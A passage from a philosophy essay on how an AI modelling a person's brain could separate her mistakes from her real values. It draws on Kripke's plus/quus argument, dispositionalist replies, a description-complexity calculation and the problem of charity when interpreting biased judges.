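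Whether this helps interpret Mara's medium voltages depends on the theory of content. Suppose people have thanked her for her half-hearted help over the years, and their thanks have kept her helping. On an extended version of Shea's theory, the medium signal would plausibly count as approval, which would favor the lenient reading. On Ku's theory, the thanks are only more sense data, so neither reading would be favored unless Mara's own brain connected the thanks with the medium signal.

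## Is a mistake part of the algorithm or a departure from it?

An AI that knows what every symbol in Mara's brain refers to still has to decide which of her choices were mistakes. Suppose she tends to tick the first name on the list in village elections when she is tired. If the AI treats this habit as a wish, it will support whichever candidate is listed first, but if it treats the habit as a mistake, it will look for the candidate she would have picked when rested.

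In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know of their language, from performance, which is what they do with it and also depends on memory and attention. The distinction seems to fit this case. "The soup the neighbour the doctor visited ate was cold" obeys the rules of English grammar, but most listeners get lost in it. Linguists attribute this to limited memory and don't add a rule against such sentences to the grammar. To treat Mara's tired votes the same way, an AI needs some fact about her that makes the habit a failure to follow her algorithm rather than part of it. The philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument that there are no such facts, even for something as simple as adding.

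### Plus and quus

The argument comes from Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose Mara has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she has always meant quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, Mara should have answered 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic's challenge is to name a fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus. The sceptic doesn't question her arithmetic or memory.

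Her past use doesn't show which function she meant, because every sum she has done has the same answer under both. She could say she meant the number she would get by counting two heaps of marbles together. The sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the ordinary result unless one of the heaps has 57 marbles or more.

A more promising answer is that Mara would have said 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objects that such dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Mara would die before hearing them in full, so a function that matches plus for shorter numbers and gives 5 for the rest fits everything she would ever say. People are also disposed to make errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function matches her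 answers, then 28 is correct and she has never made a mistake.

We could say that Mara means the function she would compute with unlimited time and memory. Kripke replies that nobody knows what a person with such an enlarged brain would do. She might go mad, or start to quadd. If we add that she would still carry out her intentions, she would give the sum, but only because we have assumed that she intends to add.

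Anyone who defines a person's values as what she would choose under ideal conditions faces the same choice. Conditions described in purely physical terms may produce someone with values she would reject, while conditions under which she "chooses according to her values" already assume we know what her values are. The limit on long numbers matters much less, because a helper never needs to know what Mara would choose between options that take a lifetime to describe.

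### A machine that fell from the sky

A computational theory of mind could say that Mara adds because her brain runs a program for adding, and that her errors are breakdowns. Kripke objected to this in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs from a transcript. Every physical machine eventually breaks down, so its whole history fits more than one program. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it. To say that a machine multiplies, we have to say that it would give the product if it did not malfunction.

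A machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to run, so malfunctioning is not a physical property like temperature. A calculator that returns zero for very large numbers is a faulty multiplier, but it is also a perfect "nultiplier", a device whose program is to return zero for very large numbers and multiply all others. The designer's intention determines which program the calculator is supposed to run. If the same object had fallen from the sky, its circuits alone would not determine which outputs were malfunctions. Brains are in that position, since no human designed them. Burgess remarks that if a god did, that god has not told us which program it had in mind.

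Chalmers's strong conditionals don't help, because a broken machine still satisfies all the conditionals of some other automaton. Researchers who study miscomputation, or how computers go wrong, have also found that identifying an error depends on a standard. In 1950 Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, which arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A computer with a software bug may make no errors of functioning, executing each instruction exactly, and still send out the wrong bills. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero argue in *On malfunctioning software* (2015) that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level of abstraction. Mara's tired vote may be like the wrong bills, since every cell may have worked normally. An engineer can check the bills against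 a specification, but nobody wrote one for Mara. A mechanist would look for one in the functions of her brain's parts, which leads back to natural selection.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a small, natural addition to the usual definition of computing a function avoids Kripke's objection without circularity. Any such addition has to specify when a device is working normally without mentioning the function it computes. That looks feasible for a calculator, whose normal conditions might be a charged battery, a moderate temperature and no cracked parts. It is harder for Mara, because being tired in the evening is as normal for her as being rested in the morning.

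In *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, Jeff Buechner holds that Kripke's case against computational theories of mind follows from his case against dispositions. If so, a successful defence of dispositions would remove the main support for Kripke's argument about machines. Burgess doubts that the argument applies as widely as Kripke thought, and does not see how it is meant to apply to theories that define mental states by their causal roles. Ku's theory is of that kind, but it identifies those roles by attributing an algorithm to the brain, so Ku still needs an answer to Kripke's argument.

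### Can a disposition survive its own failures?

Simon Blackburn's defence is that Mara's disposition to add could extend to numbers she will never live to hear, just as a glass is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas Mara would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude from this that she has the potential to win the world title.

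C. B. Martin and John Heil argue that an object can have a disposition, or power, even when something else keeps it from showing. A fire in a grate has the power to burn the house down even if a sprinkler would put it out first. On this view, Mara still has the power to add when a loud noise makes her make a mistake.

Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, accept that noise can hide a person's disposition to answer correctly, but point out that many slips come from inside the person. They compare two men who drink milk. Joon is lactose intolerant, and he remains so when he adds a lactose-digesting enzyme to his drink. Jim's own body makes the enzyme, so he is not lactose intolerant, and nobody would describe him as an intolerant man with a permanent antidote. By the same reasoning, someone whose poor memory regularly leads her to answer 456 to 189 + 277 lacks the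 disposition to answer 466. Handfield and Bird allow that a passing state such as drunkenness might hide a disposition without removing it.

If we say that Mara has both dispositions, we need a reason to count one of them as her rule, which Handfield and Bird call the privileging problem. They consider a calculator with a ten-digit display. The display limits which sums it can do, but its processor could add numbers of any length. Perhaps Mara's brain likewise has a part that adds and a separate, unreliable memory. However, adding long numbers column by column requires remembering the carry, so the part without the memory may not add them at all. We would also have to justify separating that part from the rest of her brain, and Handfield and Bird think future neuropsychology may supply the justification. This is probably the most useful suggestion in the debate for an AI with a complete model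 of Mara's brain, because the AI could look for one process that compares candidates and another that ticks the first box when the comparison stalls.

Jared Warren's 2020 account is the most detailed defence. For huge sums, Warren notes that Mara would get each step of the column method right, even though she would die before finishing. For errors, he proposes that she means plus if, in normal situations, she would give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases and rechecking would make other answers ever rarer. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her thinking. A lack of oxygen counts as interference but its presence doesn't, because human faculties evolved in air that contains it.

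Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, asks why a person's dispositions in normal situations should determine what she means. Mara has some dispositions when she is sober and others when she is drunk, and all of them are hers. Even if the sober ones match addition perfectly, that doesn't explain why they determine what she means. We can't answer that they are the correct ones, because correctness is what the theory has to explain. An AI that relies only on her sober choices makes the same unexplained assumption about her values.

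Steady errors cause a further problem. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, imagines someone who can't tell elms from beeches and calls both "elms", even when rested and in good light. On Warren's account her word "elm" means "elm or beech", although she would agree that they are different trees and that the word names only one of them. Warren's conditions would therefore exclude Mara's tired votes but not a bias she shows every morning after breakfast.

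In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Chomsky replies that attributing a rule to a speaker is an ordinary scientific hypothesis. Physicists never have evidence that leaves only one possible theory either, and they accept the best explanation they have. A linguist's theory of a speaker includes memory and attention as well as grammar, so the linguist can test where a deviation comes from. If Mara understands the sentence about the soup once she sees it on paper, the mistake came from her memory, not her grammar. A child who always says "sleeped" probably has a rule of their own. Chomsky's reply doesn't satisfy a sceptic who wants to know what makes the best explanation true, but it gives an AI a way to proceed, provided it can settle which explanation counts as best.

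### Ten slips in a thousand sums

One option is to choose the simplest explanation. Quus is plus with an exception, so the program for it is longer. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. Description complexity supplies a measure, although it depends on the choice of language. Kripke also pointed out that people know what they mean without inferring it from the simplest theory of their past behaviour. This is an objection to simplicity as an account of self-knowledge, but an AI studying Mara's brain is an outsider and has to infer what she means.

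Suppose Mara does 1,000 different sums, each with two two-digit numbers, and makes ten random slips. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten places out of 1,000, so listing where the slips fall takes about 78 bits. Recording her wrong answers takes another 75. Listing all her answers without any rule would take about 7,500 bits, so "plus with slips" is a far shorter description.

The closest rival to the hypothesis that she adds correctly but sometimes slips is a bent rule that makes an exception for ten particular sums, so that all 1,000 of her answers count as correct. Picking out ten of the 8,100 possible sums takes about 108 bits, while picking out ten of her 1,000 answers as slips takes about 78. If she does the same sums again the next day, the bent rule predicts the same ten wrong answers, while random slips would almost all fall on other sums. In this case the simpler explanation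 is the one we want, and the slips count as performance errors.

The result changes if the errors follow a pattern. In about 45 percent of these sums, Mara has to carry a one from the units to the tens. Suppose she sometimes or always forgets to carry it, and adding the pattern to her rule takes 30 bits.

| Errors in 1,000 sums | Plus, with a list of where the errors fall | Rule that includes the pattern |
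|---|---|---|
| 10 random slips | 78 bits | no pattern to include |
| 45 slips, all in sums with a carry | 261 bits | 237 bits |
| all 450 carries forgotten | 987 bits | 30 bits |

In the bottom row, the faulty rule gives a much shorter description, so the error becomes part of the algorithm. The middle row is more worrying because the error pattern is still included even though Mara carries correctly nine times out of ten. The pattern saves 54 bits per 1,000 sums before we count the bits needed to describe it, so including it shortens the total description after about 560 sums. The longer an AI watches Mara, the more of her regular errors it will include in her algorithm, and those are the errors she most needs protection from.

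A mistake can be part of Mara's algorithm without being part of what she means. We can write the faulty rule as "add without carrying" or as "add, with a fault that drops the carry". The two descriptions differ by only a few bits, much like those of the food-lover and the blunderer. Her sums alone don't show which description is right, but her other behaviour might. Suppose she counts two piles of 19 coins, gets 38, notices the clash with her written answer and says that she forgot the one. A single rule for plus then covers her counting, her shopping and her checking, and we need to describe the fault only once. If she had meant "add without carrying", she would have had no reason to correct herself. Berg makes a similar point about a person who learns what cows look like and stops calling horses "cows", which makes sense only if "cow" meant cow all along. The sceptic can still reinterpret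 Mara's counting, but each reinterpretation makes the description longer.

### Charity towards a biased judge

Charity, Ku's preference for reading people as rational, makes the problem worse for Mara's sums, though it looks like the natural way to settle the remaining cases. Somebody who adds without carrying and never slips is more rational than somebody who tries to add and fails 450 times. Charity therefore favours attributing the bent function to Mara unless the evidence from her counting outweighs it.

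The same thing happens with a moral bias. Suppose Mara sits on a committee that scores applications to a hardship fund, and for years she has given families with a foreign accent two points fewer than other families in equal need. The pattern is regular, so any short description of her will include it. She may want need alone to count and keep making the same error, or she may care less about these families, in which case every score she gives serves her utility function. If we rely on charity alone, we will choose the second reading. An AI that acted on it would discriminate on her behalf more consistently than she does.

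Ku's higher-order utility functions can correct this if Mara has a principle against the bias. She might cover the names on the forms whenever she remembers to, or raise the old scores once she sees the averages. Reading her as caring less about these families would then conflict with a standard that her brain applies, and Ku's procedure would discount the bias when it extrapolates her values.

Another member of the committee, Pavel, gives exactly the same scores and sincerely believes that local families should come first. Nothing in his brain counts against the bias, so Ku's method keeps it. A stronger kind of charity, like Williams's, which interprets people as being as reasonable as possible, might treat Pavel's scores as errors too. The AI would then be correcting something he really values, by its builders' standard of reasonableness. So an AI that relies on charity would either serve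 Pavel's prejudice as one of his values or replace part of what he values with somebody else's morality. It seems more honest to build the second policy into the AI openly, as a limit on what it will do for anyone, than to attribute to Pavel a fairness he doesn't have.

Mara's case can be less clear. She may sincerely believe that need alone should count and also that families with an accent exaggerate their need. Her scores follow from her principle and a false belief, and a helper should show her the families' bills. If she raises the scores, the belief was the cause. If she keeps finding new reasons for the same two-point deduction, the AI has reason to doubt that any belief about need explains it.
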